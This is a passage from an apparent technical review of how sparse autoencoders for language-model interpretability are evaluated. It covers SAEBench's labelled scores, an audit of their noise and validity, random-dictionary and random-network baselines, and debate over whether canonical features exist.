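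The division between known and unknown concepts is also less sharp than it sounds. Peng and colleagues call a concept "unknown" when the researcher cannot say beforehand that it answers the question, though the concept itself may be familiar, as "surprise" is. A list of familiar concepts can therefore test discovery to some extent if the method never has access to the list, as in the board-game studies. Such a test can estimate how many familiar concepts a method would miss, but not how many of the unmatched latents are mistakes, since some may be discoveries.

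## Labelled-text benchmarks and an audit of their scores

Researchers who test SAEs on language models mostly use familiar concepts, because labelled datasets for them already exist. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) assembled *SAEBench*, now the standard collection of tests. Until then, most researchers had judged a new type of SAE by how accurately it reconstructed activations at a given sparsity, and the team wanted to know whether better reconstruction brought other improvements. They trained more than 200 SAEs of seven types and scored them in eight ways, four of which use labels such as profession, language or sentiment.

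### Four scores that use labels

*Sparse probing* measures how well a few latents can detect a concept. The researchers run the SAE on labelled texts and average each latent's strength over each text. They pick the *k* latents whose averages differ most between texts with the concept and texts without it, train a linear probe on only those *k* averages, and measure its accuracy on new texts. With *k* = 1 the test resembles coverage, except that the researchers choose the latent on one set of texts and score it on another. The 35 concepts come from five datasets and include the profession described in a biography, the product category and sentiment of an Amazon review, the language of a document, the programming language of a file on GitHub, and the topic of a news article.

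*Spurious correlation removal* (SCR) tests whether an SAE keeps two concepts apart. In one task, the researchers train a probe on biographies of male professors and female nurses. The probe can separate the two groups by profession, by gender or by both. The researchers then find the latents that contribute most to a second probe, trained to detect gender, and set them to zero. Finally, they test the first probe, without retraining it, on a balanced set of male and female professors and nurses. If the latents carry gender and nothing else, the first probe now has to rely on profession. The score is the share of the lost accuracy that this recovers:

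$$\text{SCR} = \frac{A_{\text{ablated}} - A_{\text{biased}}}{A_{\text{best}} - A_{\text{biased}}}$$

Here A_biased is the first probe's accuracy on the balanced set before the latents are zeroed, A_ablated is its accuracy afterwards, and A_best is the accuracy of a probe trained on profession alone. If these are 0.65, 0.80 and 0.95, the score is 0.5. The other tasks combine different pairs of professions with gender, or pairs of product categories with sentiment.

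SCR automates an earlier procedure in which a person chose which latents to remove. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Removal Tasks* (2024) used a language model to choose them, and SAEBench uses the gender probe.

The 2024 study also introduced *targeted probe perturbation* (TPP), which does not need two correlated labels. SAEBench applies it to five professions and five product categories. The researchers train one probe for each class and find the latents that contribute most to each probe. They then zero the latents for one class at a time. Let *A*ⱼ be the normal accuracy of the probe for class *j*, and *A*ᵢⱼ its accuracy without the latents for class *i*. The score is

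$$\text{TPP} = \operatorname{mean}_{i}\,(A_i - A_{ii}) - \operatorname{mean}_{i \neq j}\,(A_j - A_{ij})$$

If zeroing a class's latents typically lowers the accuracy of that class's probe by 0.20 and of the other probes by 0.04, the score is 0.16.

SCR and TPP zero latents by subtracting each latent's contribution from the activation, so both scores depend on the dictionary vectors as well as on when the latents fire. Sparse probing uses only the latents' activation strengths.

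*RAVEL* bases its scores on the language model's own answers instead of a probe. Its labels are facts about cities (country, continent and language) and about Nobel Prize winners (country of birth, field and gender). To change the model's answer for Paris's country to Japan, for example, the researchers encode the activations for "Paris" and "Tokyo", copy the values of some latents from Tokyo to Paris, and put the changed activation back into the model. The model should then answer that Paris is in Japan but still answer that people in Paris speak French. A trained mask selects which latents to copy. The "cause" score measures how often the intended fact changes, the "isolation" score measures how often the other facts stay the same, and the final score is their average.

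In these tests, SAEs that reconstructed activations better did not reliably score better. Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed activations less well than TopK and BatchTopK SAEs, but at the usual levels of sparsity they did best on all four labelled scores. The SAE types differed clearly on SCR but fell within a narrow range on sparse probing.

Most of these findings come from Gemma-2-2B. On the much smaller Pythia-160M, Matryoshka SAEs lost their advantage on SCR. Karvonen and colleagues think that the smaller model represents professions and demographic groups too weakly for the test to work well. If so, we can learn little about an SAE from a low score on that model. They also point out that labelled concepts cover only a fraction of any SAE's latents.

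### Probing with 113 datasets

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, collected a much wider range of concepts. Their 113 datasets include seven from SAEBench and questions they expected to be hard, such as whether a headline appeared on a newspaper's front page or whether one sentence follows logically from another. In a summary, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they explain that they wanted to avoid "street-lighting effects", the habit of looking only where it is easy to look.

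The researchers trained probes on 16 or 128 latents of SAEs for Gemma-2-9B and compared them with five ordinary methods that used the raw activations. They wanted to know whether someone who already has the ordinary methods would benefit from adding SAE probes. For each dataset, they chose the method that did best on validation data and measured it on separate test data. Adding SAE probes to the options led them to choose one for 14 of the 113 datasets and slightly lowered the average test score.

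The researchers had not expected SAE probes to perform best when labelled data was plentiful, but they hoped that meaningful latents would help in harder conditions. They also tried very few examples, unbalanced classes, deliberately wrong labels, and test data of a different kind from the training data. SAE probes gave no overall improvement in any of these conditions. A latent for the phrase "living room", for example, had an AUROC of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 on French text, because it did not fire on the French phrase.

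Researchers at Anthropic had reported a slight advantage for SAE probes on a single dataset. Kantamneni and colleagues tested a wider list of datasets and found that SAE probes beat ordinary probes on 2.2% of them, so one favourable result is weak evidence of a general advantage. They could not check whether Anthropic's dataset was one of these exceptions because they did not have access to it.

Kantamneni and Engels had themselves reached a favourable conclusion in an earlier post, based on just over 60 datasets. They reported that SAE probes won 27% of comparisons across datasets and training-set sizes, and more than 60% when many of the labels were wrong. They later described their results as "substantially more negative". The longer list of datasets cannot fully explain the change, because they also changed the baselines and the way they selected methods.

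A separate experiment on 60 of the datasets shows how much the baseline alone can affect the result. SAE probes that could use latents from the whole text won 19.6% of the time against ordinary probes that saw only the activation at the last token. When the ordinary probes could also weigh information from the whole text, the SAE probes won 8.7% of the time.

The study also found problems with the labels. One dataset marks sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical, and a latent that seemed to respond to ungrammatical text often did not match its labels. The dataset marks "Our love their" as grammatical, for example. The researchers had three language models classify 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority answer differed from the dataset's label for 25% of them. On those sentences, the latent matched the majority more often than the ordinary probe did. A benchmark that relied on the original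 labels would have counted these matches as errors. However, the models' answers depended on the wording of the prompt, so they are not reliable labels either.

Another dataset's task is to distinguish ChatGPT's text from text by people. One latent reached an AUROC of 0.82, but it fired mainly on punctuation. The ChatGPT texts were more likely to end in a full stop, so the latent could score well without detecting anything else about authorship. The chess latents for check similarly depended on a plus sign.

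An SAE may have found the right features even if it performs worse than ordinary probes. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that even a list of the model's true features might give only a small advantage. Their results are stronger evidence about whether SAEs are useful for classification than about whether SAE latents match the model's true features.

Kantamneni and colleagues also compared eight types of SAE released over about two years and found no statistically significant improvement in probing. Either the newer types were no better at isolating these concepts, or the test was too imprecise to detect an improvement.

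The 113 datasets now form their own benchmark, the *SAE Probes Benchmark*, which the software package *SAE Bench* offers alongside the original sparse probing test.

### Scoring one SAE five times

David Chanin, one of SAEBench's authors, tested the scores in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (May 2026). The audit covers the four labelled scores, the 113-dataset version of sparse probing, and the score for machine-written explanations.

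Chanin first scored the same SAE five times with different random seeds. The seed affects such things as which examples the test uses and how its probes train, but the SAE, a public one for Gemma-2-2B with about 65,000 latents, stays the same. Any variation is therefore noise. If *s* is the standard deviation of the five scores, two SAEs scored once each must differ by at least

$$\lvert \Delta \rvert^{*} = 2.78 \times \sqrt{2} \times s \approx 3.93\,s$$

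before the difference is significant at the 95% level. The factor √2 is there because both scores are noisy. The factor 2.78, instead of the familiar 1.96, allows for the uncertainty of estimating *s* from only five runs.

| Score | Average | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing with 113 datasets, 1 latent | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Original sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
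| RAVEL, final score | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| SCR, 10 latents zeroed | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 latents zeroed | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 10 latents zeroed | 0.025 | 0.010 | 0.039 |
| TPP, 50 latents zeroed | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

With 10 latents zeroed, the smallest reliable difference in TPP is larger than the TPP score. SCR is less noisy. Its smallest reliable difference is 0.031, so it can detect the 30–40% gaps that Karvonen and colleagues reported between types of SAE, but not the smaller gaps between variants of one type.

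The 113-dataset version of probing is about nine times less noisy than the original. Averaging over 113 concepts instead of 35 would reduce independent errors by a factor of only about 1.8, so the larger number of concepts probably explains only part of the difference. The newer version also sets each probe's regularisation strength by cross-validation, which makes the result less sensitive to training details.

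RAVEL's final score has a standard deviation of only 0.001, although the cause and isolation scores it averages have standard deviations of 0.019 and 0.018. The deviations in the two scores must nearly cancel, which suggests that runs that change the intended fact more often also disturb the other facts more often.

### Following the scores during training

For the second part of the audit, Chanin trained four SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens and scored them at 28 points along the way. Two were BatchTopK and two were Matryoshka, with 50 or 100 active latents. Most scores rose as training went on, but TPP fell for all four SAEs when the test zeroed 50 or more latents. SCR fell for both BatchTopK SAEs even with 10 latents zeroed, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens.

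Chanin regards a falling score as a clear sign that the score is wrong, but this assumes that more training makes an SAE better at what the score measures, which it may not. Training rewards reconstruction and sparsity, and sparsity can encourage absorption and the merging of concepts, so an SAE could reconstruct activations better while separating concepts less well. The decline is a reason to suspect the score, but finding out whether the score is wrong or the SAE has become worse requires SAEs whose quality is known in some other way.

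Chanin also trained four variants of the Matryoshka SAE that differed in one setting, each from three random starting points. Researchers often choose between variants as similar as these. Only seven of 34 scores differed clearly between the variants. Four of these measured reconstruction or the share of latents in use, two came from the 113-dataset probing test, and the last was RAVEL's final score. For nine scores, including SCR and TPP with 10 latents zeroed, the best variant was different for each starting point. That is fewer than expected by chance, since choosing at random among four variants would give three different winners 37.5% of the time, or for about 13 of the 34 scores. The variants may also have been almost equally good at isolating concepts, in which case even an accurate score would not have separated them.

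### Artificial concepts

The third part of the audit uses SAEs of known quality. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on activations from the SynthSAEBench generator, using the original study's five SAE types at seven values of L0. The audit measures their true quality by MCC or F1 score against the known features.

Synthetic activations have no professions or languages, so Chanin had to invent concepts for the benchmark. The simplest involve a single feature, such as "feature 1,347 is firing". Others are Boolean combinations, such as "features 17 and 1,098 are both firing" or "features 12 and 123 are both firing, or feature 1,037 is". Chanin included these combinations because a concept that people find natural may not correspond to one feature. For example, a model might represent "the letter L" with separate features for the capital and lowercase forms.

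These SAEs again have 4,096 latents for 16,384 features. Chanin assumes that each SAE learns roughly the 4,096 most common features and treats the rest as out of reach. Concepts made from out-of-reach features serve as a *negative control*. If an SAE has no latents for these features, its score on these concepts should depend little on its quality. A third group of concepts mixes both kinds of feature.

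Sparse probing uses 92 such concepts. For TPP, Chanin used 60 groups of four features that share a parent in one of the generator's trees. Only one feature in each group can fire at a time, so the four are alternatives, like the professions. SCR needs two concepts that can occur together, so the features in each pair come from different trees. Out-of-reach features occur together too rarely to provide a negative control for SCR.

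### How well the scores track true quality

Chanin ranked the 35 SAEs by each score and by the truth, then calculated Spearman's ρ between the two rankings. It is 1 if they agree completely, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The table gives the results with 16 latents for probing and 10 zeroed latents for TPP and SCR.

| Score | Concepts | ρ with MCC | ρ with F1 |
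|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | Single features within reach | +0.49 | −0.22 |
| Sparse probing | Boolean, within reach | +0.87 | +0.51 |
| Sparse probing | Boolean, mixed | +0.82 | +0.46 |
| Sparse probing | Single features out of reach (control) | +0.19 | −0.37 |
| Sparse probing | Boolean, out of reach (control) | −0.22 | −0.53 |
| TPP | Within reach | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP | Out of reach (control) | +0.42 | −0.03 |
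| SCR | Within reach | +0.65 | +0.41 |

Chanin counts a score as successful if it tracks either measure of quality. Sparse probing does well by this standard because its correlation with MCC is positive for all the concepts the SAEs could have learned and low or negative for the controls. TPP does badly, since it is unrelated to MCC for features the SAEs could have learned and tracks MCC better for features they are not supposed to have learned.

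However, sparse probing accuracy on single features within reach was above 0.99 for almost every SAE, even though their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. A probe that combines 16 latents can detect a feature almost perfectly even when none of their directions is quite right. The score is therefore useful for identifying a poor SAE but hardly helps to tell a fair one from a good one. Boolean concepts are probably harder to detect, so their scores would differ more between SAEs, which may explain their higher correlation.

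The correlations with MCC also need some caution, because MCC tended to stay level or rise as L0 increased. A score that just rose with the number of active latents would also correlate positively with MCC.

More surprisingly, SCR ranked a perfect SAE below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs when 10 latents were zeroed. Chanin built the perfect SAE with 4,096 true directions as its dictionary and the true strengths as its output. As more latents were zeroed, SCR's correlation with MCC fell from +0.65 to −0.15 at 100 latents and −0.64 at 500, so better SAEs tended to get lower scores.

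The fixed number of latents may explain this result. In a perfect dictionary, the unwanted concept occupies one latent, or two if the concept is "either of these features". Zeroing 10 latents then removes at least eight others, some of which may help detect the concept the probe should keep. A worse SAE may spread the unwanted concept over more latents, so zeroing 10 of them does less damage to other concepts. If this explanation is right, the result is less worrying for a concept such as gender, which even a good SAE might represent with many latents for names, pronouns and titles.

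Sparse probing does not test an SAE's dictionary, which is half of the SAE. Chanin took a real SAE for Gemma-2-2B and shuffled its dictionary, so that each latent fired as before but had another latent's direction. The sparse probing score barely moved, from 0.858 to 0.857, and the score on the 113 datasets stayed at 0.881, because neither test uses the dictionary. RAVEL fell from 0.697 to 0.290, and SCR and TPP fell almost to zero. The most reliable score in the audit comes from probing, so a researcher who wants to edit activations with the latents needs another test as well.

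### Changing the synthetic data

Chanin repeated the comparison on three variants of the synthetic data. In the first, active features varied more in strength. In the second, features fired half as often, and in the third, 1.5 times as often. The table shows each score's correlation with MCC among the trained SAEs.

| Synthetic data | Sparse probing, single features within reach | SCR, 10 latents zeroed |
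|---|---|---|
| Original | +0.49 | +0.65 |
| More variable strengths | +0.90 | +0.90 |
| Features fire half as often | 0.00 | +0.30 |
| Features fire 1.5 times as often | +1.00 | −0.10 |

SCR ranks the SAEs almost perfectly on one variant and no better than chance on another. Chanin concludes that SCR is unreliable and that noise from sampling the tasks could not produce a difference that large. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because each variant has only five trained SAEs and one set of tasks. With five items, the correlation between two unrelated rankings has a standard deviation of 0.5.

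The correlation for sparse probing also ranges from 0.00 to +1.00. Chanin attributes the zero to the way MCC rises and falls with L0 on that variant, not to a fault in the score. If that is correct, a low correlation can come from the measure of quality or the choice of SAEs as well as from the score being tested. This may also apply to SCR.

The results also changed for the negative control, single features out of reach. When Chanin included the perfect and damaged SAEs in the comparison, sparse probing's correlation with MCC for these features was +0.23 on the original data, +0.67 with more variable strengths and +0.73 with more frequent firing. Chanin suggests that when these features fire often enough, a probe can detect them indirectly through latents for related features. In that case, they no longer work as a negative control.

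Like SAEBench, the audit therefore depends on its own reference set. Chanin chose the generator, the concepts built from its features and the measure of true quality, and each choice affects the result. Making features fire more often removes SCR's agreement with MCC. Replacing Boolean concepts with single features lowers sparse probing's correlation from +0.87 to +0.49, and replacing MCC with F1 lowers it further, to −0.22. A synthetic test can show that a score fails under particular conditions, but researchers would need to know which conditions resemble a given language model to decide whether the failure matters for that model.

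### What carries over to language models

Chanin recommends that researchers stop using TPP and SCR. The case against TPP is stronger, because at its usual setting it is mostly noise on a real SAE and unrelated to MCC on the synthetic ones. SCR is moderately noisy and correlates reasonably well with MCC on the original synthetic data, but its results depend heavily on how many latents are zeroed. Without these two scores, the SAEBench evidence for Matryoshka SAEs comes mainly from probing, RAVEL and a test for absorption. In November 2026, six months after the audit, *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) still used SCR and TPP.

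In tests on real models, Chanin measured noise on four public SAEs from three language model families and found similar patterns, but followed scores during training only on Gemma-2-2B. These experiments can show that a score is unstable or changes in an unexpected direction, but not that a stable score measures how well an SAE recovers features.

The synthetic comparison also omits RAVEL and the explanation scores. Chanin could not check them against known features because RAVEL needs a language model that can answer questions and explanations need text. RAVEL's low noise is encouraging, but its validity remains untested.

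Sparse probing passed the synthetic check, but only for concepts that are single features or simple combinations of two or three. Chanin warns that even a score that passes may be biased on language models, and that nobody can measure the bias without knowing the models' features. A label such as "nurse" might correspond to one feature, a loose collection of hundreds, or nothing that the model represents as a unit, and the best way to score an SAE on it could differ in each case.

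## Random baselines: what a score must beat

Even a score with little noise is hard to interpret until we know what a method that had learned nothing would get. A random baseline provides this bottom of the scale, as the perfect dictionary in Chanin's audit provided the top. *SAE-Audit* (2026), a study of language models that predict clinical trial outcomes, included a random baseline. For each labelled attribute of a trial, it chose the best single SAE latent on half of the trials and scored it on the other half. The average F1 was only 0.40, but random directions reached 0.22 and single neurons 0.14, so the SAE had learned something about these attributes. If the random directions had scored 0.38, the same 0.40 would have been weak evidence of that.

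*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Some brain regions seemed to respond, because the standard analysis made many comparisons without correcting for them. The paper reports a similar result for BERT, a language model, with random weights. A simple probe on its activations could still partly predict whether a sentence from a film review was positive. Correcting for multiple comparisons removes the weakest results of this kind. It is harder to deal with effects that are well above chance but no larger than those the same method finds in a random network.

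Researchers use two controls. A *random dictionary* keeps the trained network but replaces some or all of the SAE with random values. If it scores as well as the trained SAE, the score is no evidence that training the SAE achieved anything. A *random network* has the same architecture as the original but random weights, and researchers train an ordinary SAE on its activations. If that SAE scores as well as one trained on the original network, the score is no evidence that the latents reflect anything the network learned. An SAE can beat one control but not the other. For example, an SAE that has a separate direction for every word in the vocabulary would easily beat a random dictionary, but it might score no better than an SAE trained on a random network, where each word also has its own direction.

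### Freezing parts of the SAE

In February 2026, Korznikov and colleagues applied the first control to two language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. They trained ordinary SAEs and three restricted versions. The *frozen decoder* has a fixed dictionary of random directions, and training adjusts only the encoder, which determines when latents fire and how strongly. In the *soft-frozen decoder*, each dictionary vector can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. In the *frozen encoder*, each latent detects a fixed random direction, and training adjusts only its threshold and the dictionary.

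The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active latents at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, averaged over three training runs. Guessing would score 0.50 on both probing tests. The causal editing test is RAVEL, which changes one fact about a city or person and checks whether the other facts stay the same.

| Version | Explained variance | Probing, 1 latent | Probing, 5 latents | Causal editing |
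|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The test of machine-written explanations had GPT-4o-mini describe each of 200 latents and then use the description to judge which of 100 passages activated it. Half of the passages did, so guessing would score 0.50. The fully trained SAE averaged 0.90 and the soft-frozen one 0.88. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of the latents scored above 0.7.

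No single frozen version in the table matches the trained SAE on every score. When Korznikov and colleagues say that the baselines "match" fully trained SAEs, they are using the best frozen version for each score, which is the frozen decoder for probing and the soft-frozen decoder for editing. Across both models, trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on single-latent probing, 20 of 30 on editing, and all 30 on explained variance. The remaining comparisons do not show that the two are equal, because three runs are too few to detect a small difference.

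Still, the frozen versions score uncomfortably close to the trained SAE. On single-latent probing, the trained SAE scores 0.22 above chance and the frozen encoder 0.14, so latents that detect random directions achieve more than half of the trained SAE's improvement over guessing.

The number of latents can explain much of this. Suppose that activations with and without a concept form two round clouds whose centres are *d* standard deviations apart. If a detector's direction has a cosine similarity of *c* with the line between the centres, its best accuracy on a balanced test set is

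$$\text{accuracy} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{c\,d}{2}\right)$$

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard Gaussian distribution below *z*. With *d* = 4, a detector pointing exactly along the line is right 98% of the time. Gemma-2-2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions, and the SAE has 73,728 latents. The best of that many random directions typically has a cosine of about 0.09 with the line, for an accuracy of 57%. But real activations vary far more in some directions than in others. If all the variation lay in 100 dimensions, the best cosine would be about 0.4 and the accuracy 79%. This advantage would persist on new data, because the chosen direction really does point partly towards the concept.

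The editing score needs a different lower reference point. An edit that did nothing would score about 0 for changing the intended fact and 1 for preserving the others, for an average of 0.5. A failed training run confirms this. A JumpReLU SAE with a frozen decoder, trained on Llama-3-8B, explained none of the variance and probed at chance, yet it scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained version. At layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B, every version scored between 0.49 and 0.51, so the test barely worked there, and the near-ties are not evidence that random dictionaries edit as well as trained ones. At layer 12, the trained SAE reached 0.72 and the soft-frozen decoder matched it with 0.73, while the frozen decoder's 0.55 was only slightly better than doing nothing.

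### How random are the frozen versions?

The frozen versions are only partly random, because part of each still learns. With a frozen decoder, the encoder can still learn when each latent should fire, and the probing and explanation scores depend only on that. This is also why shuffling a dictionary barely changed the probing score in Chanin's audit. The frozen decoder is therefore a poor baseline for a model that has learned nothing on these two scores, but it does show that a dictionary of random directions hardly prevents the encoder from learning useful latents.

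The soft-frozen decoder is less restricted than it sounds. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any of its 73,728 vectors being able to reach a given feature's direction is below 10⁻³¹⁵. But a vector can be useful without reaching it. A vector of length one with a component of 0.8 along its starting direction has

$$\sqrt{1 - 0.8^2} = 0.6$$

left over for any direction at right angles to it. Each latent can therefore reach a cosine of about 0.6 with a feature of its own, whereas two random directions in this space typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The result could be a tilted copy of a good dictionary, not a random one.

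Korznikov and colleagues also tried a minimum cosine of 0.95, which limits the component of each vector perpendicular to its random starting direction to 0.31 of the vector's length. Editing scores fell from 0.73 to 0.68 and single-latent probing scores from 0.66 to 0.64. Evidently, a dictionary can do fairly well on these measures even when its vectors point mostly in random directions. SAEs trained without this constraint may be similar, at least early in training. After 5% of one such SAE's training, most of its vectors were still close to where they had started, but its explained variance was already 0.80, compared with 0.86 at the end.

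The frozen encoder is the fairest baseline for scores that depend on when latents fire, and trained SAEs beat it by a clear margin on those scores. The paper's first version concluded that current SAEs "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". The revised version describes the findings as a criticism of evaluation methods and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". It recommends training all three baselines alongside any new type of SAE and comparing it with them on each score separately.

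### SAEs trained on random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the second control in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, first released as *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. They trained TopK SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on three random versions of each. The first version was the model before any training. The second replaced every weight with noise of the same mean and variance as the trained weights. The third did the same but kept the trained *embeddings*, the vectors that represent each token at the input.

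They also needed a case in which the explanation score should fail, so they ran the trained model with each token's embedding replaced by fresh noise. The same word then had a different vector every time it appeared.

The researchers scored machine-written explanations for 100 latents from each SAE. Trained and random networks had similar scores across model sizes and layers, while the noise inputs had much lower ones. Reconstruction measures were also broadly similar, except for loss recovered, which is meaningless for a random network because its predictions are already useless.

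The latents suggest why the explanation scores were so close. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model with every weight randomised, one latent fired on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". Another fired on "Christian" in "Hans Christian Anderson" and "Christian leaders". A random network starts with the same vector each time a word appears and applies the same operations to it, so the word's direction remains recognisable in later layers. A latent that fires on one word is easy to explain and predict. The scores fall when noise inputs remove this consistency.

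To measure the difference, Heap and colleagues computed how widely each latent's activity spreads over the vocabulary. If *p*ₜ is the share of a latent's total activation that falls on token *t*, its entropy is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

A latent that fires on one token has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight has an entropy of 3. In trained networks, entropy rose from layer to layer, but in random networks it stayed low. Only the trained networks had many latents that fired on a wide variety of tokens and still had good explanations. Consistent with this, *Single-Token Features as Extreme Monosemanticity* reports that, among 3.5 million latents from five trained models, those that respond to a single word are concentrated in the earliest layer.

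Bricken and colleagues had found much the same in 2023, when they trained an SAE on a one-layer model with random weights. Many latents responded to single tokens, and the researchers could find no sensible interpretation for the rest. In the online discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one reply to Heap and colleagues cited this earlier test and argued that the problem was the explanation score, because it rewards the easiest latents. Heap and colleagues now largely agree. They claim only that a high average explanation score cannot show that SAEs learn something extra from trained networks, not that SAEs learn nothing extra.

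They offer two hypotheses about why random networks suit SAEs at all. The first is that text already has a sparse structure and random layers preserve it. If an input is a sparse sum of directions, **x** = **Dz**, multiplying it by a random matrix **W** gives

$$\mathbf{W}\mathbf{x} = (\mathbf{W}\mathbf{D})\,\mathbf{z}$$

which is a sum with the same sparse strengths **z** and new directions. The second is that random layers create sparse structure themselves. In a test with artificial data, the outputs of a small random network were almost as easy to rebuild sparsely when its inputs were pure Gaussian noise as when they contained sparse features. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more in language models.

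### Reading words and computing positions

In the board games, random networks scored far below trained ones: for chess pieces, coverage was 0.11 for random networks and 0.48 for trained ones. This is probably because a network has to compute a board position from the whole sequence of moves, whereas the words of a text often reveal its label. If "she" appeared in 90% of biographies of women and 5% of biographies of men, a latent for that word would identify the person's gender with 92.5% accuracy. The text "e4" in a chess record shows that a piece moved there, but not whether it is still there twenty moves later.

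If this explanation is right, a random network should do well on the chess concepts that need little computation. It does well on "player has a queen", which the move number largely predicts, but fails on *en passant*, which depends on the position. The scoring rule also widens the gap between the two, because it excludes pieces on their starting squares.

A random network also fails to detect check, even though the plus sign that marks it should make it easy to detect. This is probably because the researchers read the activation several characters after the sign. SAEBench's probing test instead averages each latent over the whole text, so an informative word counts wherever it appears. The contrast between chess and text therefore depends partly on where researchers read the activations, not only on what the network has to compute. Researchers could separate these two factors by scoring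 check in a random network both ways.

The evidence on text is also less direct than on chess. Heap and colleagues scored explanations rather than labelled concepts, and Korznikov and colleagues used labelled concepts only on trained networks. The sentiment probe on random BERT shows that a text label can be partly read from an untrained network, but it doesn't show how SAEBench's whole list would score.

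If this explanation holds, an SAE may score as well on a random network as on a trained one because the reference concepts are too easy. A test for French text cannot show whether an SAE has found learned features, because a latent for a common French word will pass it. This defence does not work for a tie with a random dictionary, because the network in that comparison is trained. Its activations contain whatever it has computed, and random directions can pick up part of that. Korznikov and colleagues did not test their frozen SAEs on board games, so it is unknown how close a random dictionary would come to the chess scores.

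### Scores that pass, and scores that do not

A tie can also be the fault of the score. On single-latent probing, the trained SAE and the frozen decoder differ by only 0.03, which is less than the smallest reliable difference between single runs in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*

Combining many latents can also hide a real difference between an SAE and random directions. *SAE-Audit* found a large gap between the two when it scored single latents. But a probe on the SAE's latents predicted whether a trial would be completed only 1.8 percentage points better than a probe on random directions, with an interval from −1.2 to +4.9. When predicting the number of participants, the SAE probe had a smaller error than a probe on 107 random directions, but about the same error as one on 408. A weighted sum of enough random directions can approximate almost any direction in the activations,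 so the performance of a probe with many inputs depends little on how good the latents are.

*SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) ran the random-dictionary control on its own finding. The study used an SAE to detect changes that fine-tuning makes to a model's activations. With the SAE, the effect was about 16 standard deviations from the ordinary variation between training runs. With random directions in place of the SAE's encoder, it was about 17, on a slightly different measure. The study concludes that the change is real but is not evidence about the SAE's latents, although it tested only one random dictionary.

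Some measures do separate trained from random networks. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) measures how strongly each latent before a block of a Pythia model affects each latent after it. Trained networks had fewer strong effects than networks with random weights. The difference was modest for ordinary SAEs and much larger for SAEs trained to have few strong effects. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), SAEs for a GPT-2 with random weights again had high explanation scores. But when the researchers retrained the SAEs from a different starting point, some latents recurred for the trained GPT-2 and not for the random one.

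Recurrence is still not evidence that the network uses a latent. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders in a Structured Continuous Model* examined a network that forecasts the volatility implied by option prices. Five groups of latents recurred across training runs, each matching a familiar financial concept. Only one group affected the forecast more than matched random latents did when changed. This group represents how an option's agreed price compares with the market price, and its effect was about 4.5 times that of its random baseline. Probes could read several of the other concepts from the latents, but changing those latents affected the forecast no more than changing random ones did.

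## Whether there is one correct set of features

Any test that scores a method against a list of concepts, such as one that penalizes an SAE for missing a concept, assumes that the network has a definite set of features and that the list at least samples that set. Synthetic activations meet these conditions because a researcher chose the features used to generate them. Nobody has shown that a trained network meets them, and the Othello dispute and the four dictionaries that could all represent Mary both give reasons to doubt it.

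Researchers take three positions on whether there is one correct set of features. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that there is, and that larger SAEs recover more of it. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, are unsure whether such a set exists, and advise researchers to pick whichever dictionary suits the task. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, set the question aside. Because nobody has a list of true concepts to compare an SAE with, they ask only that repeated training give the same result.

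### Comparing dictionaries of different sizes

Leask and colleagues call a set of units *canonical* if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit can be split into smaller ones). They trained eight SAEs, with 768 to 98,304 latents each, on one layer of GPT-2 Small and compared them in two ways.

The first method, *stitching*, inserts a latent from a larger SAE into a smaller one and measures the reconstruction error. If the error falls, the latent adds information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it rises, the smaller SAE already had the information and now counts it twice, so the researchers insert the latent in place of its counterparts. Because trying every combination would take too long, they classify the latents by their highest cosine similarity to any latent in the smaller SAE, with a cut-off of 0.7 for GPT-2.

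Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 have no close counterpart in the smallest. One of them fires on the phrase "make sure", and its cosine similarity with the nearest latents in the smallest SAE is only about 0.3. The smallest SAE's error is 0.59 higher on inputs where this latent fires than on other inputs. For the second-smallest SAE, which has the latent, the increase is 0.29.

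The smaller dictionary is therefore incomplete, but a single correct list could still exist, since a small dictionary has to leave something out. Some of the larger SAE's other latents are harder to reconcile with such a list, because each resembles several of the smaller SAE's latents at once, as if it combined them.

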